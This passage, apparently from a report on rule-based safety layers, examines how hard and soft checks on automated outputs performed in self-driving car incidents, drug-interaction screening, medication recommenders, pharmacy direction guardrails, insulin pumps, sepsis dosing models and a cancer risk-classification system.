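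Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, a second layer that could have acted, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the preliminary report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018). That report also stated that the system was not designed to alert the driver. Later accounts describe an audible alert that came too late to help.

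Uber's worry about erratic braking had some basis. Its cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves since September 2016 and were the striking vehicle in only two, according to Smart Cities Dive. These figures do not show how many of the other 35 crashes followed needless braking.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber afterwards removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also changed the software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, and to keep an object's track when its classification changed.

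### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a car, but a stopped car blocks the road. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, therefore programmed its driverless cars to pull over after some kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, causing severe injuries.

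According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator that November, this fallback was selected because the collision-detection software had classified the crash as an impact on the car's side, and the rule for that kind of crash was to pull over out of traffic. The system had not recognized that a person was under the car. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that a side camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software did not identify or track them.

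A check on the path ahead would not have prevented this. The lane to the kerb could be clear and the manoeuvre legal, but the danger was beneath the car, where the planner did not check. In the earlier notation, f(s) was reasonable for the state the software had recorded but dangerous in the real one. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar crash.

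Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe the same problem in homes. A robot that abandons a task while holding a hot drink still has to put the drink down safely, so stopping or moving away may do harm. They argue that a robot should keep a restriction in force until it has evidence that the danger has passed. A car following this rule would not move after hitting a person until the person's location was known.

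### Waymo's and NVIDIA's layers in 2026

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, runs a separate validation layer in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says the layer verifies the trajectories that a generative model produces. Waymo's newer *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

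Waymo's layer sounds like SafetyNet, but the company calls it "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It is therefore unclear how much of the layer consists of rules that an engineer could read and test one by one. According to the earlier account, the main model also supplies signals for validating trajectories, so some of its faults could cause errors in the layer too, unless the layer has other sources for the same information.

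NVIDIA's design keeps the neural network and the system that checks it further apart. Its driving software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the new CLA, runs an end-to-end neural network for ordinary driving alongside what NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack. The safety stack has its own perception and planning, according to NVIDIA's product page, so it won't necessarily repeat the network's mistakes about what is on the road. Neither description covers what the car does when their outputs conflict. In the CLA the system is driver assistance, so the human driver is still the final fallback.

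Neither company's descriptions say how often the layer intervenes, how many safe trajectories it blocks or what share of dangerous ones it catches. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but this result is for the whole system, including its sensors, maps and training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the validation layer contributes. The five-star safety rating that NVIDIA cites for the CLA likewise covers the car's crash-avoidance features, not how work is divided between the two stacks. SafetyNet's small 2021 experiment is more informative about what a layer adds, because it compared the same network with and without one.

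Waymo does argue that some layer of this kind is necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios notes that the argument suits Waymo, whose rivals are betting on end-to-end systems.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

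On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

The rule for a dark traffic light was sound. According to the account Waymo published a few days later, its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation of its choice from remote staff and wait for the answer before going ahead. So many cars did this at about the same time that the requests formed a backlog.

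If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and a car that joins it will wait 15 minutes. Each car has made a cautious choice, but together the waiting cars block the streets. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because the staff would answer within seconds.

None of the cars had the information that the whole area had lost power, which would have explained the dark signals and made confirmation unnecessary. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It announced an update that would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures.

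## Medicine: checks for interacting drugs

A check for interacting drugs compares a written list of the drugs a patient takes with a written list of pairs that experts consider dangerous together. It usually has more time than a car's rule layer, which has a fraction of a second to act and depends on what the sensors detect. Hospitals and pharmacies already run this check on doctors' orders, so most of the evidence about it concerns human prescribers, but the same software can check a model's prescription.

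### From a product name to a warning

Suppose a patient takes lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, along with three other medicines, and a model proposes diltiazem for high blood pressure. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, describe a lookup that they ran on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C., area. With severity grades and a response added, it works like this:

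1. Find the ingredient of each product. The order is for a 360-milligram slow-release capsule of diltiazem hydrochloride. RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's standard list of drug names, links the capsule to diltiazem hydrochloride and then to plain diltiazem. In the same way, a 20-milligram lovastatin tablet becomes lovastatin.
2. Form every pair of ingredients. The order within a pair does not matter.
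3. Look up each pair in a table of known interactions.
4. Read the severity grade. One common scale runs from A (no known interaction) through B (no action needed), C (monitor the patient) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination).
5. Respond. The hospital decides which grades block the order, which produce a warning and which produce nothing.

Each of n drugs can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

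n(n − 1)/2

The patient's five drugs form 10 pairs, 4 of which involve diltiazem. Eight drugs form 28 pairs and twenty form 190, which a computer can check far more easily than a tired doctor can.

An interaction's severity grade depends on who assigned it. NDF-RT, a drug reference from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gave the combination of diltiazem and lovastatin the lower of its two grades. An expert panel working for the US government's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) put the same pair on a list of 360 critical interactions, which also includes clarithromycin with simvastatin.

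The first step can also fail. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a popular research dataset records warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated drugs. Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, so a check that compared product names could let a patient receive a double dose of a blood thinner.

### What a table of pairs misses

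Reducing a prescription to pairs of ingredients discards much of what a pharmacist would consider:

- Dose. A low dose of lovastatin may be acceptable with diltiazem when a high dose is not, but the first step removes the strength. Dose limits need rules of their own.
- Timing. Calcium tablets stop the body from absorbing much of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin if the patient takes both at once. Taking them several hours apart largely avoids the problem.
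- Kidney function. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, describe a 71-year-old with chronic kidney disease for whom a model recommended ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. The danger comes from one drug and one patient, so a table of pairs can't contain it.
- Three drugs together. A diuretic, an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure and a painkiller such as ibuprofen each affect the kidneys in a different way. The combination of all three can be more dangerous than the grades of the separate pairs suggest.
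- Drugs absent from the record. The ONC list includes St John's wort with several HIV drugs, but patients can buy St John's wort without a prescription, so it may be missing from the record.

Some hospital software has extra rules for drugs that conflict with a patient's condition. However, the review *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* (2025) reports that systems checking drugs in pairs typically ignore the patient's age, organ function and genetics. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for medical AI agents, therefore has separate scores for the share of prescribed pairs with a serious interaction and the share of drugs that conflict with the patient's condition, such as kidney failure or pregnancy.

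### How far the databases disagree

Most hospitals buy their table from a specialist company. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, compared three such products and ran them on the same set of prescriptions:

| Database | Drug pairs (millions) | Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First DataBank | 1.6 | 25 |
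| Micromedex | 4.5 | 145 |
| Multum | 4.8 | 84 |

Together the three databases contained 8.6 million distinct drug pairs, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three. A hospital that switched from First DataBank to Micromedex would see nearly six times as many alerts with the same patients and doctors.

The figures in millions make the tables look larger than they are, because they count pairs of products rather than pairs of ingredients. If two interacting ingredients are each sold in ten combinations of strength and form, that one interaction accounts for 100 product pairs.

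The databases agreed much more about the most serious interactions. Each covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that the ONC list would have raised. Their severity grades also matched more often than not, especially for drugs that doctors should never combine. They disagreed mostly about which milder or less certain interactions to include.

Free sources did worse. Peters and colleagues found that NDF-RT contained 58% of the 360 critical pairs and DrugBank, a research database, 59%. Eighty-eight of the pairs were in neither source. Among 35.5 million pairs of drugs that patients had received together, NDF-RT flagged about 808,000 and DrugBank 1.17 million, but only 383,000 were flagged by both. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped publishing interactions in NDF-RT in November 2014, although several medication apps had been using them.

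Later comparisons also found that the databases often disagree. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* examined six blood thinners in three databases used in Switzerland and found 2,496 interactions, of which 13.2% were in all three and 63.8% in only one. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* checked real patients' drug lists against three databases, and 18.9% of the interactions appeared in all three. In one database, Stockley's, 37.4% of the interactions were rated severe, compared with 0.9% in another, MediQ.

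*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, from 2026, compared how three databases graded 107 interactions. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. The databases differed less in how often they advised avoiding or replacing a drug (23%, 13% and 15% of cases respectively). A check that blocks combinations the database advises avoiding would therefore depend less on the choice of database than one that blocks every "major" interaction.

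Listing a drug pair in the database has no effect unless the hospital's software acts on it. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* used simulated orders to test 19 record systems at 13 US sites. Only 69% of the high-priority pairs produced an alert.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Taking warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause serious bleeding. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested whether a stricter rule would keep doctors from ordering the two together.

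The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened as usual. The other group had a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

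| Group | Alerts | Desired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's review board had at first rejected the trial because the hard stop seemed so effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. After six months the board ended the trial early. Four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, though none were harmed.

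At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desired responses. The stop therefore added about 85, or 21 for each delay. Whether these were worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 prevented a bleed. The measure doesn't show this, because it also counts a doctor abandoning a necessary order as a success.

Blocking these four prescriptions was itself a risk because, unlike most prescriptions, they could not wait. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that the hospitals abandoned the warning. They went back to having a pharmacist call when someone orders both drugs. About 300 of their patients a year still received the combination, some for good reason.

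The trial tested human prescribers, who could examine the patient and insist on the order, so it does not show how often blocking a model's orders would delay treatment. But a model's request for both drugs may also be right, so a layer that blocks it needs to alert a pharmacist quickly.

### Why doctors override warnings

Most interaction rules produce warnings that doctors can override, and doctors override most of them. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90%. The rate can be even higher for allergy alerts, a related check. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. The patients had an average of 11 alerts each, which helps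 explain why few clinicians stopped to consider any one of them.

A doctor who overrides an alert may be right to do so. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the particular patient. In this report's terms, the irrelevant alerts were false blocks, except that a doctor could dismiss them. A doctor can also act on a warning without cancelling the order. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* studied patients whose doctors had overridden alerts about heart rhythm disturbances, and found that the doctors often monitored the patient but seldom changed the treatment.

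The strength of the rule makes a large difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures for human prescribers at a specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

These alerts also cover doses, quantities and unsuitable uses. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the gap partly reflects the kind of mistake. Doctors may be more willing to correct an obvious overdose than a prescription for a doubtful use. Strom's randomised trial is better evidence that a stricter rule by itself changes behaviour.

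A model is not subject to alert fatigue, so developers could make it respond to every drug-interaction warning. However, this would turn every soft rule into a hard one, including the many that doctors have good reason to dismiss.

### Recommenders that limit interactions

A medication recommender is a model that proposes a patient's whole drug list from the diagnoses, procedures and earlier treatment in the record. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, built a well-known example using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They measure safety by the interaction rate:

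interaction rate = listed pairs in the recommendation / all pairs in the recommendation

SafeDrug limits this rate through a penalty in training, so it is not an output rule layer. Developers choose a target, γ. While the rate is at or below γ, training pursues only accuracy. Above it, the weight on accuracy falls to

β = max(0, 1 − (rate − γ)/0.05)

and the rest of the weight, 1 − β, goes to avoiding interactions. With a target of 6% and a rate of 8%, β is 0.6. At 11% or more it is zero, and training ignores accuracy until the rate comes down.

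Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several targets. They measured accuracy by comparing the recommendation with what the doctors had prescribed, dividing the number of drugs on both lists by the number on either:

| Target γ | Interaction rate | Drugs recommended | Match with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 13.8 | 0.420 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 17.6 | 0.474 |
| 6% | 5.9% | 19.9 | 0.521 |
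| 8% | 7.2% | 20.8 | 0.525 |

Even with a target of zero, some drug pairs listed as interacting remained, and the recommendations matched doctors' prescriptions much less closely. The weaker match doesn't prove that patients would have received worse treatment, because the doctors themselves often prescribed listed pairs.

In these records, 8.08% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed were on the list. The average visit involved about 11 drugs, which form 55 pairs, so a rate of 8% means four or five listed pairs per visit. If each pair had an independent 8% chance of being on the list, only about 1% of such prescriptions would contain no listed pairs. The true share is probably higher because listed pairs tend to cluster in some patients, but a strict ban on listed pairs would still block a great many prescriptions in intensive care.

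Yang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have prescribed some of these pairs by mistake, and argue that a model should recommend such pairs at a lower rate than human experts. This is reasonable for dangerous pairs, but the list doesn't identify them reliably. It comes from TWOSIDES, a dataset of statistical links between drug pairs and reported side effects. SafeDrug also applies the list to whole classes of drugs, so the check treats simvastatin the same as any other statin.

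*DNMDR* (2025), a later recommender, gives the example of a real patient who was prescribed a blood-pressure drug and a potassium supplement. It reports side effects for the pair including gastric ulcers, nerve damage, dermatitis and heart failure. The list is so varied that some of these may come from the illnesses of people who take both drugs rather than from the drugs themselves, and a doctor could well decide that a particular patient needs both. A hard rule is easier to justify for a short list of critical pairs, on which the commercial databases largely agree.

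Another weakness of the interaction rate is that adding harmless drugs lowers it. A list of five drugs with one dangerous pair has a rate of 1 in 10. Adding five unnecessary drugs that interact with nothing reduces the rate to 1 in 45, although the patient still takes the dangerous pair.

### Applying the limit to a finished model

*From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) applies an interaction limit to the output of an existing recommender without retraining it, which is much closer to an output rule layer. The recommender scores every drug for the patient, and the layer selects a list whose interaction rate is within the limit.

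The obvious method, repeatedly removing the lower-scoring drug from an interacting pair, can remove far more drugs than necessary. Suppose drug A scores 0.9 and interacts with B, C and D, which score 0.8 each and don't interact with one another. If the rules allow no listed pairs, the method removes B, C and D in turn because each scores lower than A, leaving one drug with a score of 0.9. Removing A instead would have kept the other three, with a total score of 2.4.

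Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with an optimiser that considers the whole list at once, as projection does. They also tested an improved stepwise method, which first removes the drugs with the most interactions and then tries exchanging one drug for another. All three had to return the same number of drugs for each patient, so none could meet the limit by prescribing less. These are the matches with doctors' prescriptions:

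| Limit on the interaction rate | Simple removal | Improved stepwise method | Whole list at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.411 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| 10% | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| 8% | 0.379 | 0.396 | 0.403 |

The optimiser, which chooses the whole list at once, always did best, and its lead grew as the limit tightened. At the 8% limit, simple removal discarded an average of 2.0 of the drugs that doctors had prescribed to each patient, compared with 1.4 for the optimiser. The improved stepwise method closed most of this gap, so a hospital without an optimiser would lose little by using the stepwise method.

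Even the strictest limit, 8%, allowed around 28 listed pairs per patient, because the lists averaged 27 drugs, or about 350 pairs. The layer must also keep the list the same length, so it replaces each drug it removes with another that scores well. That is fair for an experiment, but a clinic would not want the layer to add a drug merely because it had removed one. Agarwal and colleagues say that their results do not establish clinical safety, and that the limit ignores severity, dose, timing and organ function.

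### Language models with and without a database

Language models can miss drug interactions when they check prescriptions using only what they learned in training. Blotske and colleagues tested three models on 750 cases that pharmacists reviewed. Given one drug and two candidates, the models picked the candidate that interacted with it in 82% to 87% of cases. When they had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, they were right in 69% to 80% of cases. Even among pairs that doctors should avoid altogether, the models missed about a fifth to a quarter.

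Blotske and colleagues note that ordinary database software finds every interaction in its table. The models in this test, GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B, were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a lookup takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to rely on a model's memory for pairs already in a table.

Raising too many alerts is the opposite problem. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave ChatGPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked only for interactions of grade D or X. They compared its answers with UpToDate, a commercial database:

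| UpToDate's grade | ChatGPT-5 alerts |
|---|---|
| D or X | 80 |
| B or C | 297 |
| No interaction | 349 |

Only one in nine of ChatGPT-5's alerts was serious enough to report by UpToDate's standard, and ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions of grade D. UpToDate is an imperfect standard, given how much databases differ, but doctors already override most alerts and are unlikely to welcome seven more per patient. The paper's sensitivity of 69.8% measures how often ChatGPT-5 chose D over X when UpToDate did, or the reverse, depending on how one reads the table. It doesn't measure how many interactions ChatGPT-5 found.

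*Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports more favourable results, with leading models outperforming pharmacists on a range of prescription-review tasks, especially complex multiple-choice questions and spotting errors. Knowing pharmacology is a different skill from checking every pair of drugs without omission, and a hospital can use a model for the first and a database for the second.

Jiang and colleagues combined the two in a system that prescribes. One copy of a language model proposes a drug list, a second copy criticises it, and they repeat this for up to five rounds. A rule-based check then removes the lower-scoring drug from interacting pairs until a severity-weighted score is within its limit. It also removes drugs that are unsuitable for the patient. The team tested the system on 100 hospital visits and then removed one part at a time:

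| Version | Interaction rate | Match with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.7% | 0.312 |
| Without the rule-based check | 1.8% | 0.295 |
| Without the critic | 0% | 0.187 |

The rule-based check made almost no difference to the interaction rate, probably because the critic had already dealt with most of the problems. The small gain in accuracy is well within the reported variation. A test of 100 visits is also too small to show whether the check would catch rare but dangerous drug pairs, which is the main reason to have the check.

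The version without the critic prescribed no interacting drugs, but only because it prescribed so few drugs that it left some of the patients' illnesses untreated. An interaction check can't detect this, since even an empty prescription satisfies every rule about pairs of drugs.

Comparing recommended drugs with doctors' prescriptions is not a very sensitive test either. GAMENet, an older recommender in the same study, gave nearly every patient the same 25 drugs but scored 0.301, close to the full system's 0.312.

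The critic did catch problems that a table of interacting drug pairs would miss. The first draft for the 71-year-old with kidney disease contained ketorolac and the diabetes drug metformin. The critic flagged both because of the patient's kidneys, and the model replaced them with paracetamol and insulin.

In other cases the system was too cautious. Jiang and colleagues examined the 23 visits with the poorest match. In 8 of them, the system had dropped a whole class of drugs because of poor kidney or liver function, when a lower dose would have allowed treatment to continue. They suggest letting the critic adjust the dose as well as remove the drug.

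## Medicine: limits on doses and on what may be automated

A prescription can pass every drug-interaction check and still harm the patient because the amount or the timing is wrong. Some patients take methotrexate once a week, for example, and taking the same dose every day can kill them.

### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

When a prescription reaches a pharmacy, a technician usually retypes the doctor's directions in plain language and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds a mistake and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a near miss. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests directions to Amazon Pharmacy's technicians. It works in three stages:

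1. Hundreds of rules turn abbreviations and jargon into plain words.
2. A small language model extracts the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The team trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled and 10,000 artificial ones built from them.
3. Pharmacy logic fills some gaps from a drug catalogue, puts the parts in a standard order and applies five guardrails.

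The language model therefore never writes the sentence that the patient will read. If the doctor writes "1 tab po qd", the model only picks out the parts, and the pharmacy logic assembles "take one tablet by mouth once daily".

The guardrails are hard rules, and MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these is true:

- an extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet;
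- the model has extracted two values for the same part;
- there is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one;
- there is no frequency;
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The fallback is for the technician to type the directions without help.

Pais and colleagues had experts review the systems' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and count the errors that would have led to near misses. T5, a language model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and finished directions, made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). The best version of Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64). Both models are old, so these ratios are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

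The comparison with T5 illustrates what guardrails contribute. They blocked about 20% of MEDIC's suggestions (Amazon rounded this figure to the nearest 20% for confidentiality). In the other 80% of cases, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC, but it did worse overall because it also answered the difficult cases, with misleadingly high confidence.

For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made about 151, including 58 in cases that MEDIC answered. The other 93, about 60% of T5's errors, were in the fifth of cases that the guardrails blocked. T5 with the same guardrails might therefore have made fewer errors than either MEDIC or T5 alone, though the team did not test this. The count also favors MEDIC because it treats blocked cases as free of errors, even though a technician then has to type the directions and may get them wrong.

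In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives 33% in its abstract, results and discussion, and Stanford Report's summary, *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025), gives about 33%. AHRQ PSNet's summary, which has the same title as the paper, gives 3%, which is probably a typing error.

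The 33% comes from comparing the periods before and after Amazon replaced its earlier system, which already included rules, with the whole of MEDIC. It therefore does not isolate the effect of the guardrails. MEDIC also warns technicians when what they type differs from the doctor's directions, and nobody ran it in the pharmacy without its guardrails. In their breakdown of the blocked suggestions, Pais and colleagues emphasise the role of the drug catalogue, which the first guardrail depends on.

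The warning function flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors that pharmacists had caught. All 795 cases contained errors, so the test measured the share of errors caught but not false alarms. The function did worse on wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue was incomplete. Its performance in live use differed from the 95.1%.

None of the five guardrails sets an upper limit on the dose. If the model extracted "once daily" from a weekly methotrexate prescription, the direction would still have a verb, a dose and a frequency, so it would pass unless the catalogue specified how often patients take the drug. If the doctor wrote "daily" by mistake, comparing the label with the prescription would not catch the error either; that would take a rule specific to methotrexate.

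### Limits on automated insulin

Insulin pumps have had rules limiting the dose for years. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause seizures, coma or death. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Many of these programs use conventional control engineering, but the same limits can apply to a dose calculated by a learned model.

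Suppose a patient's target is 6 millimoles per litre and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 3. The model proposes a rate, y, in units per hour for the next half hour, on top of the steady background supply. G is the sensor reading and A is the insulin still active from earlier doses. Three illustrative rules apply:

- Suspension: if G is below 4, the pump stops all insulin, including the background supply.
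- Active insulin: the new dose plus A may not exceed the amount needed to reach the target, so 0.5y + A ≤ (G − 6)/3. If A alone exceeds that amount, the pump gives no extra insulin.
- Maximum rate: y ≤ 2.

The sensor reads 15, half a unit is still active and the model proposes 6 units per hour:

1. The reading is above 4, so the pump keeps running.
2. Lowering glucose from 15 to 6 takes 3 units. Half a unit is already active, which leaves 2.5 units, or 5 per hour over the half hour. The layer cuts the proposal from 6 to 5.
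3. The maximum rate cuts it again, to 2 units per hour.

The patient receives 1 extra unit in the next half hour. If the reading is right, this is slower than necessary but does no lasting harm, since the pump can give the rest later.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong and the patient's glucose is really 7.5. The half unit already active would have brought it to 6 without any further dose. The rules pass exactly the same output as before, because they use the same reading as the model. If the sensor stays stuck at 15, and none of the insulin wears off in the meantime, the result is:

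| Time with the wrong reading | Extra insulin given | Level that glucose is falling towards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 units | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 1 unit | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 2 units | 0 |
| 90 minutes | 2.5 units | Below 0 |

A level of 3 needs prompt treatment, and the last two rows show that the dose could kill. The active-insulin rule eventually stops the pump, but only at a total that would be right for someone whose glucose was 15. The suspension rule never applies because the reading never drops.

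The maximum rate doesn't depend on the sensor, so it still gives the patient some time to notice symptoms or check with a finger-prick test. A fixed cap on active insulin would also work despite the bad reading. With a cap of 1.5 units, the pump would stop giving extra insulin after the first half hour. But the same cap would delay treatment whenever a reading of 15 was correct.

Lying on a glucose sensor during sleep can make it read too low, and the pump then withholds insulin from someone who needs it. A few hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Stopping delivery is therefore a safe fallback only for a limited time, and Medtronic's early pumps with automatic suspension resumed it after at most two hours.

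Good evidence supports the suspension rule on its own. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 patients to a pump and sensor with or without automatic suspension. Over three months, patients with the rule had 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose per week, compared with 2.2 for the others. Their average glucose control was no worse, and no one developed ketoacidosis. These pumps delivered preset doses without a learned model, so the trial measured the effect of the rule alone.

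### Constraints on sepsis treatment

An insulin pump adjusts the dose of one drug to reach a known target. Choosing doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder because doctors disagree about the best treatment. They give fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Several research groups have trained models on past intensive-care records to recommend how much of each to give.

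In *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) first mapped the hospital's workflow from the patient's measurements to the model's recommendation and the doctor's decision, then looked for ways the model could cause harm at each step. A major hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure surge or collapse.

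Clinicians normally raise or lower the dose gradually. Some earlier models recommended large jumps because they chose each dose based on the patient's current condition without considering the previous dose. To address this hazard, Jia and colleagues set a requirement on how much the dose could change from one recommendation to the next, and redesigned the model to meet it. When they tested the new model on data from past patients, it recommended fewer abrupt changes.

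An output rule layer could enforce the same requirement with a rate limit, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a large dose increase immediately. The limit would therefore work better as a soft rule that a doctor at the bedside can override.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. With clinical experts, they defined four hazardous decisions, which were giving too little or too much fluid, and too little or too much vasopressor, for the patient's condition. One example is withholding vasopressors from a patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

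The team then counted hazardous decisions in past intensive-care records. The original AI Clinician, which had no constraints against such decisions, recommended fewer of them than doctors had made in three of the four scenarios. The difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. When the team added penalties for hazardous decisions and retrained the model, its recommendations became safer still, with no loss in estimated performance.

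The comparison may be unfair to doctors, who might have withheld a drug for a reason missing from the records, such as a family's decision to stop treatment. The team selected the data to limit this problem. Nobody treated a patient on the new model's advice, so its "estimated performance" is calculated from the outcomes of other patients who received other treatment.

Both studies applied the constraints only in training, but the experts' definitions would also work in a rule layer on the output. The AI Clinician chooses from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so that layer could mask the hazardous ones before each choice.

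### EndoGov: cases that a rule decides outright

In some cases a medical guideline already determines the answer, and a model's prediction can only introduce errors. For example, doctors sort patients with endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb, into four risk groups, partly by how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. But if the tumour has a mutation in the POLE gene, European guidelines put the patient in the low-risk group even when the tumour looks aggressive.

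A model trained for average accuracy can get these patients wrong. The mutation is rare and aggressive-looking tumours usually are dangerous, so the model may learn to rely on appearance. Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, call this a logic blind spot, and built a system that separates the evidence from the decision:

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

Here x is the patient's data, P is a set of three AI agents that report on the tissue images, the molecular tests and the clinical record, and R is the set of rules from the guidelines. G makes the final decision. If the reports trigger a high-priority rule, such as the one for POLE, G applies it without a language model. Otherwise, a language model reasons from the relevant passages of the guidelines, and a final check compares its answer with the rules.

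This goes further than a layer that corrects a finished answer. Dai and colleagues argue that a correction at the end comes too late to affect which evidence the system gathers, and that it makes the decision harder to audit. But in cases that a fixed rule covers, both designs give the same result if they receive the same facts.

EndoGov put 94.3% of 541 patients in the right group based on their records. It broke a fixed rule in 0.93% of the cases that triggered one. Using a different language model did not change how well EndoGov followed the fixed rules, as expected if the language model takes no part in those cases.

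On a second set of 95 patients, EndoGov's accuracy was 84.2%, while neural networks trained on the first set scored below 31%. This gap exaggerates the benefit to patients, because the correct answers came from the guidelines built into EndoGov, which gave it a large advantage. Dai and colleagues accept that the result does not validate EndoGov against patients' outcomes.

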